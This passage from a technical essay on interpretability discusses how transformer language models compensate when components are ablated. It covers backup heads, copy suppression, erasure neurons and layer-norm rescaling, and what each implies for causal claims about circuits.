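With all eleven heads removed, Mary still scores higher on average, and the model answers 71% of the prompts correctly. On those prompts, the answer doesn't depend on the name movers or even on the two groups together. Some other part of the network is enough to produce the answer when it is free to respond to the removal.

In the last row, however, which applies Halpern's freezing test to everything except the name movers, the average margin is 0.06, almost a tie. On prompts where the margin falls below zero, the name movers, or some of them, count as a cause of Mary's win by themselves, while on prompts where it stays above zero, they are at most part of a larger joint cause. Because the average is so close to zero, both kinds of prompt are probably common, so the average can't show which verdict applies to a given prompt.

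The model prints "Mary" only if its logit is higher than that of every other token, including "John". Erramilli points out that a smaller margin between the names changes which one the model prefers only if it crosses zero, and that a third token may rank above both. This could happen on this task, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%. If the logit of "the" is 0.2 below that of "Mary", a fall of 0.28 in Mary's logit would change the output, although the model would still prefer "Mary" to "John" by a wide margin.

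## Components that already opposed the removed head

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, about half of the recovery came from heads outside the backup group. Together, those heads had lowered the margin in the intact run. Such a component can raise the margin by opposing the answer less than before, without writing the answer.

Rushing and Nanda explain the mechanism with two components. An early one adds x to a logit, and a later one that depends on it adds −0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. Erasure is this partial cancelling of an earlier output. If an experimenter zeroes the early component, the later one may have nothing to cancel and also add 0. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

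Anti-erasure alone can't preserve an answer. Suppose x is 2 and all other components add b to the margin. The intact margin is b + 0.6, and removing the early component reduces it to b. If b is 0, the two names tie, even though the network has "repaired" 1.4 of the 2. If b is 0.5, Mary still wins, but only because of the 0.5 that other components were already adding. An idle backup head that restored the same 1.4 would leave the margin at b + 1.4, so Mary would win even if b were 0.

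### Copy suppression

The best-understood eraser is L10H7, an attention head that is one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied how it works. On the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will be repeated. L10H7 responds by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

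Copy suppression is most of what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect, and 80% of the ones they sampled fitted this pattern. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. The head also makes the model less confident. Subtracting its direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. L10H7 therefore operates regularly, without another head having to fail first.

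In the Mary and John task, that job is to push against the right answer. The name movers write "Mary", L10H7 attends to "Mary" because the model is about to predict it, and the logit of "Mary" falls, though not by enough to change the model's choice. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin changed. L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total rise across all the later heads. A separate test indicated that the name movers control these two heads almost entirely on this task, so McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 39% to copy suppression.

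When the name movers predict a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. Both effects raise the margin.

Backup heads and negative heads also seem to respond to different parts of the name movers' output. In the input to these later heads, McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of that output that points towards the correct name's logit. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they must be reading something else in the output. That fits the suggestion that a head leaves a separate signal that its task is done. The negative heads depend partly on the name direction.

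A suppressor can also have a backup. L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary", which leaves less for L11H10, one layer later, to suppress. Removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress the name more. L11H10 is therefore a backup for L10H7 in lowering the logit of "Mary", and one could ask whether L10H7 preempted it. But both heads oppose the outcome "the model prefers Mary", so a claim that a head is a backup needs to name the outcome.

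### Erasure neurons

Erasure also happens in MLP layers, as the results for the late layers of Chinchilla 7B suggested. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda removed L10H11, a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and, for each token, picked the neuron whose direct effect rose the most. That neuron's direct effect was typically negative in the intact run and became less negative after the ablation.

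Much of the rise in the MLP layer's contribution came from neurons that had been pushing against the answer before the head was removed. The layer as a whole contributed positively on almost all of these tokens. Measuring only the layer would therefore show a component that supported the answer before the removal and supported it more afterwards, which is the pattern of partial overdetermination.

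Picking the neuron with the biggest rise on each token favours neurons that started low, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern. But if chance explained all of it, the chosen neurons would tend to end up about as far above zero as they had started below it. Most stayed negative, as a weakened eraser would.

A few neurons account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda measured this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B. In Llama-7B, they removed head L30H8. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. They also suspect that around 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that mostly cancel out, so the few large changes don't fully describe how the layer responds.

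The erasing neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Neurons that suppress particular groups of tokens may generally behave this way, each mattering only when the model is about to predict a token in its group. Averaging over many prompts would make each of these neurons look unimportant.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

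In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition without removing any components. For each token, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector that one whole layer adds to the residual stream and the vector that the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was already there, the average similarity would be zero or positive.

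Over about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2 in five of the seven model families tested: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Pairs of neighbouring layers typically ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, and the lowest value was −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each network, and layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

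That is far more than chance would produce, because two independent random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, almost never have a similarity below −0.1. Training produces the opposition, which was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so this kind of correction can't explain how backup heads work in GPT-2 small, the source of most of the evidence about them. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the absence, because GPT-2 and Phi-3 both apply it after their attention and MLP blocks. If they are right, dropout works against this form of erasure, although early work on backup heads suggested that it might create self-repair.

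A negative similarity could arise because both layers react to something earlier. To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's vector in the second layer's input, from zero to double its normal size, and measured the change in the second layer's output. Doubling the vector made the second layer oppose it more, and shrinking it reduced the opposition. The change was nearly linear, so the second layer does adjust to the first layer's output.

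When Patrawala and colleagues removed the vector entirely, the similarity became positive, most strongly in the early layers. The next layer now wrote in the direction of the missing vector. If it had only stopped erasing, the similarity would have risen no higher than zero. The rise from a negative value to zero is anti-erasure, but anything above zero is new support of the kind a backup provides. The researchers caution that the extreme settings put the network in states it never reaches on ordinary text, and that the support at full removal may come from another self-repair mechanism unrelated to the correction they describe.

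The correction is also selective. They computed how each layer would respond to a small change in its input along different directions, focusing on the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which held a little over 15% of that output's variance. In many of these directions the response was close to −1, so the layer would undo nearly all of the change. In others it was around +0.5, so the layer would amplify the change by about half. They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which can gather more context, removes the wrong ones. For the last part of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two that don't fit. They have not tested this directly.

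If the hypothesis is right, many corrections help the answer. A layer that cancels a wrong candidate has a negative cosine similarity with the previous layer but a positive effect on the correct token. Cosine similarity only compares the two layers, so finding out which of them opposed the answer requires measuring each layer's contribution to the logit margin.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues ask whether a component that appears to compensate has switched on or has been following the same rule all along. They vary the strength of the disturbance instead of deleting the earlier component once. They test instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on judging whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one fact, and the margin is the score of the correct verdict minus the score of the wrong one.

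In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they have on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the margin. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core, and they play the part of the primary head here. The dose λ measures how much of the core's normal signal is left. If a is the core's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner, then:

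activation at dose λ = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The core has its intact value at λ = 1 and its partner's value at λ = −1. At λ = 0 it is halfway between them and gives no information about which statement the model is reading.

Standard ablations correspond to arbitrary points on this scale. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, which is further than a full swap. Doing the same on the false statement gives λ = +2, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it. The dose of a mean ablation is close to 0 on average, but its magnitude reached 5.1 on single pairs.

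They then measured what later units contribute at each dose. A unit here is a single neuron or a single output direction of a head or MLP layer. Its contribution E is the part of the margin that disappears when the unit takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the core under the same intervention in both runs. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

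The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope, γ, is how strongly it responds to the core. Of 81 units that could read the core's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, which the paper calls counterweights, γ was negative, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. The other 16, the relays, had a positive γ, so their contribution fell.

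The paper features one counterweight from each model. The table gives the sum of each counterweight's contributions on true and false statements. The λ = 0 column is the fitted intercept, and the other columns are measurements.

| Model | Intact, λ = 1 | Neutral, λ = 0 | Swapped, λ = −1 | Beyond a swap, λ = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −2.14 | −0.44 | +1.09 | +3.94 |
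| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.74 | −3.58 | −1.01 | +8.73 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.52 | −0.79 | +0.07 | +3.17 |

All four units opposed the correct verdict in the intact run. At the neutral dose, the closest to an ordinary removal, they all still opposed it, but less strongly, which is plain anti-erasure. Ahmad and colleagues emphasise that all four ended up supporting the verdict, but the large positive values come from a dose far outside the core's range on ordinary statements.

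At λ = −1, the core pushes toward the wrong verdict, so a unit that opposes the core pushes toward the right one. In Gemma, the featured unit made up for 17% of what the swap had erased on true statements and 25% on false ones. It did so by opposing a misleading signal, so these positive values don't show that it could supply the verdict without a signal to oppose.

To test the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at ½ and −½. The predictions were typically within 9% of each unit's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the results well. By the paper's error measure, straight lines between neighbouring measured points fitted about four times better, and a parabola about six times better. The test shows a smooth, slightly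 curved response, which is still evidence against a unit that stays flat until the core fails and then jumps. As with the averages for the backup heads, though, jumps at different doses on different pairs could average out to a smooth line.

These results come from one task and one token, the verdict. The units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays can't be generalized to the rest of the network. Beyond a full swap, the responses level off and the linear fit no longer holds. The pretrained versions of the four models, before instruction tuning, behaved the same way.

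### Released or recruited

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases a coupling already active in the intact model, and that no component reacts to the damage. They extend this conclusion to backup heads. If they are right, it might seem that nothing was preempted, because the supposed backups were already active before the damage.

The experiments support the claim about couplings, since the weights alone partly predict how strongly a unit responds to the core. In each model, the units whose input weights aligned best with the core's output tended to have the largest slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment doesn't predict the sign of γ, and it predicts the size of the intact contribution about as well as it predicts the slopes.

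However, a backup head can be coupled to a primary head without contributing while the primary is active, just as a sprinkler system is connected to its smoke detector before any water flows. Early preemption requires such a coupling, because removing the primary could not activate a backup that wasn't already disposed to respond. In the model of a primary head P and a backup head B, the equation B = 1 − P holds in both the intact and the ablated run, and it explains why B is inactive while P is active.

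What decides the case is the sum own + γ, which is the unit's contribution at λ = 1, in the intact run. The four cases from the earlier comparison, in which the primary adds 2, have these values if removing the primary means setting λ to 0:

| Case | own | γ | Intact run, own + γ | Primary removed, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Overdetermination | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
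| Partial overdetermination | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Erasure | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |

Three of the four cases have a negative γ and would therefore be counterweights. Finding a counterweight therefore rules out only full overdetermination, where the later component does not respond to the primary.

The published fits give both numbers for each unit in the four models. Among the 52 counterweights, own + γ is negative for 40, positive for 9 and zero to three decimal places for 3, so most of them opposed the verdict in the intact run, as the paper says. The exact count means little for Llama, where 13 of the 18 values lie within 0.004 of zero.

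Some of the exceptions look like backups. In Mistral, neuron 4907 of layer 24 has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributed only 0.002 in the intact run and would contribute 0.095 with the core neutral. A preempted backup would behave this way, but the effect is very small, since Mistral's margin averages nearly 6 per statement. These figures also combine true and false statements, so the neuron may have helped with one kind and hurt with the other. Another Mistral unit, an output direction of head 20 in layer 22, went from 0.219 to 0.302, as a partial backup would, but the line fits its data poorly.

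The sign of γ can also mislead in the other direction. Neuron 1021 of layer 24 in Mistral is a relay, with a slope of +0.007 and an intercept of −0.013. It moved with the core but slightly opposed the correct verdict in the intact run.

### The dose law on the name-moving heads

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They treated two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core, and exchanged the two names to create partner prompts. Ten heads of interest come later in the network. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes. The paper lists the slopes without the intercepts, so own + γ is not available for these heads. Other experiments do show what most of the heads were doing in the intact run:

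| Head | Slope γ | Follows the law | Behaviour in the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −0.886 | yes | Suppresses Mary |
| L11H2 | −0.127 | yes | Favours John |
| L10H2 | −0.084 | yes | Copies both names |
| L11H6 | −0.058 | yes | Attends to Mary, contributes little |
| L10H0 | −0.055 | yes | Copies Mary, a main contributor |
| L11H10 | −0.035 | no | Suppresses Mary |
| L11H9 | −0.018 | yes | Copies both names |
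| L10H10 | −0.018 | yes | Copies Mary |
| L10H6 | −0.012 | no | Copies Mary |
| L10H1 | −0.004 | no | Copies Mary |

L10H0 most clearly shows that a head with a negative slope need not oppose the answer. It is one of the three name movers, and it writes "Mary" in the intact run. Its negative slope means only that it would write "Mary" more strongly if the two name movers before it wrote "Mary" less strongly. L10H7 also has a negative slope, so the law gives it the same label, but it lowers the logit of "Mary".

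The backups measured by Gong and colleagues provide a better test, because their intact contribution is known. Their total contribution was already positive in the intact run, whereas pure opponents would have started negative and risen towards zero. The backups also responded almost linearly as the name movers were weakened, which fits the dose law. With the name movers' strength on a scale from 0 to 1, an average backup has an intercept of about 0.10, a slope of about −0.06 and an intact contribution of about 0.05. It was already coupled to the name movers and supported the answer while they were working, and its support about doubled without them.

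The same head can be both "released" and "recruited", because the rule that governs its response existed before the ablation but its extra contribution did not. Calling the backups counterweights is as misleading as calling them dormant if it suggests that they opposed the answer.

The dose experiment may also miss part of what recruits the backups. Changing λ alters which name the core favours, but every dose preserves what the core writes for both names. If a backup head responds to a signal that some name has been moved, the signal would remain after the swap and the head's contribution would look flat across doses. L10H6 looks flat in the table, although its contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers completely. This can't be the whole explanation, because mean ablation also preserves what the core writes for both names and still exposes the backups. The flat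 result may also depend on the choice of replacement value, since Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for all ten heads with a different one.

They accept that their experiments don't rule out what they call genuine gating, in which a component has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after the ablation. Such a component would certainly be a preempted backup, but a backup that responds linearly and happens to contribute nothing at λ = 1 was preempted just as much.

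### Why an eraser is neither a backup nor a joint cause

Unlike a preempted backup, an eraser would not produce the answer in the primary head's absence. Its contribution to the answer after the removal is at most zero, so something else must produce the answer in the ablated run. The margin falls less than the primary's direct effect would suggest because the eraser was already cancelling part of that effect before the removal.

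An overdetermining cause must be enough to produce the answer, or at least belong to a set of components whose joint removal would eliminate the answer. An eraser fails this test too, because removing it raises the margin. If x is 2, b is 0.5 and the eraser writes −1.4, the margin is 1.1 with the eraser and 2.5 without it. Adding an eraser to a set of supporting components can only make that set less likely to be enough. An eraser could count as a cause only in the weak sense that the answer would have been lost if the eraser had opposed it more strongly, which is true of any component that could have written against the answer.

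It is harder to settle whether the primary head caused the answer. With b at 0.5, the answer survives the head's removal. If the experimenter also freezes the eraser at −1.4, however, the margin falls to −0.9 and the answer changes. By Halpern's test, the primary head is therefore a cause of the answer by itself. Yet the only opposition it overcame was opposition it had triggered. Similarly, if someone puts poison and its antidote into the same drink, the drinker survives because of the antidote once we hold the poison fixed, but nobody would credit that person with saving a life. The analogy isn't perfect, because the primary head also added 0.6 more than the eraser took away, so it did strengthen the answer. But the part of its output that cancelled its own opposition looks like a cause only because the test holds the eraser in place.

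This makes it harder to detect preemption by freezing components. Freezing only the components with a positive contribution in the intact run would avoid the problem, but it would miss a head whose contribution changes from negative to positive after the removal.

Some components switch from opposing the removed heads' answer to supporting it, so they belong partly to each category. L11H2 favoured John in the intact run but supported Mary once the name movers were removed. If its contribution had gone from −0.3 to +0.2, the standard measure would record a repair of 0.5. Of this, 0.3 would be opposition that stopped, and 0.2 would be new support, the only part that could replace anything the name movers had written.

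## Rescaling by layer normalisation

Backup heads and erasers both reduce the effect of an ablation by changing what they write to the residual stream. The final normalisation can also reduce it, even when every remaining component writes what it wrote in the intact run. It divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number, and the logits they produce grow a little.

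### The formula

GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the stream's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. Rushing and Nanda point out that both can cause this kind of repair.

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. The heads and the MLP of each Pythia layer run in parallel, so nothing comes after this head except the normalisation. Let S be the divisor in the intact run (σ in the logit formula) and S′ the divisor after the ablation. If z is the final stream, w the correct token's vector, h the head's output and h′ its replacement, then:

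logit before = z · w / S

logit after = (z − h + h′) · w / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit before + ΔDE)

ΔDE is (h′ − h) · w / S, the change in the head's direct effect measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the first line from the second gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, which the ablation reduces to zero. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so 0.29, or 58% of the head's contribution, is repaired without any other component taking over the head's role.

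Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, which here simplifies to (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE). The last bracket is the combined contribution of all the other components, 14.5 in the example. For a given ratio S/S′, the repair is therefore a small percentage of that combined contribution and hardly depends on the head's own. For a head with a direct effect of 2 on the same token, the repair would be 0.26, only 13% of the head's contribution.

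### Why removal shortens the stream

A head's output adds length to the stream through its own length and through any alignment with the rest of the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 2. If the two are perpendicular, the whole stream has length 10.2, and zeroing the head gives a ratio of 1.02. Replacing the output with another perpendicular vector of length 2, as resample ablation might do, gives a ratio of exactly 1. If the head's output still has length 2 but has a component of length 1 along the rest of the stream, the ratio is about 1.11 for zeroing and 1.09 for the perpendicular replacement, because the replacement restores the head's length but not its alignment.

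Rushing and Nanda attribute the shortening to this agreement. They expect the most shortening on tokens where the head has a high direct effect, because other components are probably pushing towards the same token there.

Their measurements fit this account. They ablated L11H2, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on a million tokens of the Pile and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. These percentages don't measure the size of the effect, which varies between heads. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of one last-layer head changed the ratio much more than the other ablations did, while all three had similar effects for another head in the same layer.

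### The estimate of 30%

Removing a different last-layer head of Pythia-160M lowered the correct logit by less than the head's direct effect, as in the last layer of Pythia-1B. With zero ablation, the logit sometimes rose even though the head had contributed positively to it. Under the formula, this happens whenever the first term is larger than the second. For example, with a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.05, the logit rises by 0.75 − 0.525, or about 0.23.

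For heads in earlier layers, other components can also respond, so Rushing and Nanda used the part of self-repair left over from their decomposition. On each head's top 2% of tokens, they divided this leftover by the head's direct effect, clipped the ratios to between 0% and 100%, and averaged them. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models.

They call the figure directional, and it is hard to read it as more than that, because the upper cap lowers the average and the lower cap raises it. If the normalisation restored half of a head's contribution on one token and removed the same amount on the next, the capped average would be 25% although the net repair was zero. The 30% is also a share of the head's direct effect, though parts of the paper present it as a share of self-repair. If a head contributes 1 and the network restores 0.5, with 0.3 of that 0.5 coming from the normalisation,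 then the normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect and 60% of the self-repair.

A later measurement on GPT-2 small avoids the caps. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimates of each head's effect on the correct token's logit. One keeps the divisor fixed, as direct-effect calculations usually do. The other subtracts the head's output from the final stream and recomputes the divisor. The difference between them is exactly the repair or damage that the final normalisation causes when a head is zeroed and no other component responds. The average size of this difference was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%).

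The gap was zero in a version of GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned to use a constant divisor. S always equals S′ in such a model, so removing a last-layer head lowers the logit by exactly the head's direct effect.

### Two results from 2026

In a control on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues recorded the divisor of every LayerNorm in the intact run, including the ones that normalise the input to each layer, and reused these values in the ablated runs. The effect of removing a backup head grew by 0.062 on average with the divisors fixed and by 0.076 without, so the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth under fixed normalisation.

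Fixing the divisors also made the backups easier to find, raising the chance that a backup outranked another head from 0.941 to 0.983. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, because rescaling no longer inflated the scores of heads that have nothing to do with the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether rescaling explains how units respond when they alter the one or two core neurons behind a true-or-false verdict. If only the divisor changed, each unit's contribution E would become gE, where g = S/S′, so the expected change would be (g − 1) × E. They compared this with the observed change for one unit each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using true and false statements at two doses, which gave twelve comparisons. In six of them, the expected change was in the wrong direction. In the other six, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the observed change, and at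 most 0.6% when the core neurons were set to the values they take on the opposite statement.

Rescaling also can't explain why all three units' contributions to the verdict changed from negative to positive at strong doses, because multiplying a negative number by a positive ratio leaves it negative.

### Why the shares differ

These figures range from under 1% to about half, but they are shares of different quantities. The table includes the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues damaged by equal amounts. Layer normalisation was one of the sources of repair they measured in those models.

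| Study | Intervention | The share is a fraction of | Share due to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample one head, on its top 2% of tokens | The head's direct effect on the correct logit | About 30%, capped |
| Baroni and colleagues | Subtract one head at the end of the stream | The size of its effect on the correct logit | 49%, counting repair and damage alike |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zero several copying heads | Their direct effect on the margin between two names | 1% to 15% |
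| Gong and colleagues | Zero three name movers | The growth in the effect of removing a backup | About 20% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Change the values of one or two neurons | The change in a later unit's contribution to a verdict margin | At most 4.5% |

Much of the difference between the first two rows and the third probably comes from the choice of outcome. The ratio multiplies whatever outcome is measured, and a token's logit is usually much larger than its lead over a close rival. If a head that contributes 1 to a logit of 15 is removed, a ratio of 1.02 restores 0.28. If the head instead contributes 1 to a margin of 3.56, GPT-2 small's average on the Mary and John task, the same ratio restores only 0.05. Rushing and Nanda note that the effect is larger when the margin is measured against an unlikely token, whose logit may be 10 lower.

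The last two rows concern how much later components changed, not how much of a removed contribution was repaired. Rescaling can account for a small part of that change and still restore a good part of the direct effect of a last-layer head, which has no later components that could change.

Rescaling also depends on the kind of intervention. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with another, which does not necessarily shorten the stream. At the full swap, the ratio lay between 0.99 and 1.08. Beyond the full swap, the enlarged signals sometimes lengthened the stream, and the ratio for Qwen on true statements fell to 0.89. They accept that a deletion normally shortens the stream, that rescaling is then real and needs a control, and that their 4.5% does not apply to deletions. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the 30%.

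### What the rescaling does to the causal verdict

Layer normalisation runs in every forward pass, and its only information about the answer comes from the stream that it divides, so it is not a preempted backup. If the other components contribute nothing to the margin, their rescaled contribution is still zero, and if they favour John, a smaller divisor increases John's lead.

Rescaling strengthens contributions that were already present. In the example with a logit of 15, the other components supplied 14.5 in the intact run and 14.79 after the ablation. In the terms used for backup heads, their intact contribution is 14.5 and their recruited contribution is 0.29, so 98% of their eventual support was present before the ablation. This resembles partial overdetermination, with the other components as the second cause, and is close to full overdetermination. It counts as overdetermination only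 if those components are enough to produce the answer by themselves.

A common factor also can't change which of two names has the higher logit. If the outcome is that "Mary" beats "John", the final rescaling never decides whether the answer survives an ablation. It can matter only when the outcome requires a margin above some positive threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the other components supply a margin of 0.99. A ratio of 1.02 raises this to 1.01, so the answer survives the removal of the head, but it fails if the experimenter holds the divisor fixed. In this case the rescaling does what a preempted backup would do. Few real cases can depend on it, since the remaining margin has to be less than about 2% below the threshold.

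Rushing and Nanda had assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but this part of the effect seems to them a mathematical side effect of ablation changing the length of the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues' results give them some support. With constant divisors in place of LayerNorm's, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out text, against 3.01 for a model fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm left in. A network that predicts almost as well without this rescaling probably doesn't rely on it to protect its answers.

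However, the divisor also matters in ordinary runs, without ablation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP layer that write in directions with almost no direct effect on any logit. Their output makes the stream longer, which raises S, shrinks all the logits together and leaves the model less confident. When Stolfo and colleagues set six of these neurons in GPT-2 small to their average activations, the model's loss changed much more with the divisor free than with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. Baroni and colleagues found that neurons of this kind had no effect in the models with constant divisors, and that those models became overconfident.

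A component can influence the output through the divisor alone, but this affects only confidence, since the divisor carries no information about which token is right. The by-product view explains where the extra 0.29 comes from, and the overdetermination reading describes the 14.5 that the other components were already supplying, so the two are compatible.

Freezing the divisor separates the two, and Rushing and Nanda recommend it as a control, along with avoiding zero ablation. With the divisor frozen, the logit in the example falls by the full 0.5 and the measured self-repair is zero, as expected on the by-product view. But the other components still supply 14.5, so if they were enough for the answer before, they still are. The repair figure never measured this overdetermination, so it would be wrong to conclude from zero self-repair that the answer depended on the head.

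Freezing the divisor is therefore a good control for a claim that a later component took over, and Gong and colleagues used it that way. It doesn't show what the intact network would do without the head, because the frozen divisor no longer matches the stream it divides. This mismatch adds to the usual worry about unnatural states. Freezing would also hide most of an entropy neuron's effect. The divisor has to be free to change when the claim is about how confident the model would have been.

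## What each reading implies for claims about circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for some model behaviour. Researchers who describe a circuit may be claiming that a component produced a particular output, that the model needs the component, or that the circuit can be used to predict what the model will do when they remove parts of it. In a network without self-repair, one ablation would be decent evidence for all three claims. When later components respond to the ablation, some of the claims can be true while others are false, and which ones are true depends on what those components were doing in the intact run.

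### Producing, needing and predicting

A claim about which component produced an answer concerns a single run with nothing removed. If the backup heads were idle in that run, the primary head wrote the answer without them, even if removing the primary changes nothing. If the backups were partly active, the primary wrote only part of the answer. In GPT-2 small, the name movers supplied 82% of what they and the eight backups together added to the average margin. If the later components were erasers, the primary's full output entered the residual stream, but the erasers cancelled much of it.

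Whether a model needs a head depends on what the model would do without it. The primary head is dispensable if backups restore the answer, whether they were idle or partly active in the intact model, although the margin usually shrinks if they were partly active. An eraser can't make the primary head dispensable, so in that case the model needs the head unless other components are already enough to produce the answer. This matters to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour. Deleting the three name movers because they produce the name, for example, would leave GPT-2 small with a margin of 2.29 out of 2.57. Gong and colleagues warn that an analysis of the intact model can make a behaviour look localised, or removed, while the computation takes another route.

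A prediction about ablations covers ablated runs as well as the intact one. Suppose a circuit includes the primary head but omits the later components. If those components are idle backups, the circuit predicts the intact run correctly but not the run without the primary head. If they are partly active backups, it predicts both runs incorrectly. If they are erasers, it predicts too large a margin in the intact run but is correct for the run without the primary head, where the erasers have nothing to cancel.

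### Mueller's argument

Mueller notes that interpretability researchers treat a component as a cause if changing it changes the output. He argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, because the neurons in a layer act at the same time, some of them probably have similar effects, and engineers can prune or distil a network without losing much performance. He infers that testing one component at a time misses more causes than researchers expect. He argues that missing even a few causes can matter, because a network may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, which would bias the results against those kinds.

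Mueller distinguishes two forms of redundancy, preemption and simultaneous overdetermination. He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In his view, a simple ablation would find the primary component but not the backup, which appears only after the primary is gone. He wrote in 2024 that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been shown in large language models. He considers preemption the easier problem because a researcher can remove the components already found and look for new ones, whereas with overdetermination it isn't clear where to begin.

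His illustration doesn't quite match the mechanism he describes. In the illustration, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, so Billy's rock never gets to shatter it, which is late preemption. In the network, the active primary nullifies the backup's effect, which is early preemption. To establish early preemption, a researcher has to show that the backup head was held back, whereas Billy's throw is complete whether or not Suzy's rock gets there first. The backups in GPT-2 small were held back only in part.

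The claim that a simple ablation finds the primary conflicts with Mueller's own definition. He says either component is sufficient for the behaviour, and the backup will cause it when the primary is ablated. Ablating the primary would then leave the behaviour in place, so the test would miss the primary. The claim holds only when the repair is incomplete and the researcher measures something continuous, such as the margin.

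In GPT-2 small the repair is incomplete, so the test still finds the name movers, but only barely. When Gong and colleagues removed the heads one at a time, the drops in the margin totaled 0.30 for the three name movers and 0.37 for the eight backups, or about 0.10 and 0.05 per head. By direct effect, the average name mover contributes 0.84 and the average backup 0.07, a ratio of 12 instead of 2. The test therefore understates the name movers' contribution and also gives the backups a measurable effect, which they should not have under Mueller's account. Wang and colleagues instead found the name movers by changing one head while freezing the others. In the three smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues damaged, removing the copying heads raised the margin slightly, so an analyst looking for drops would have discarded those heads.

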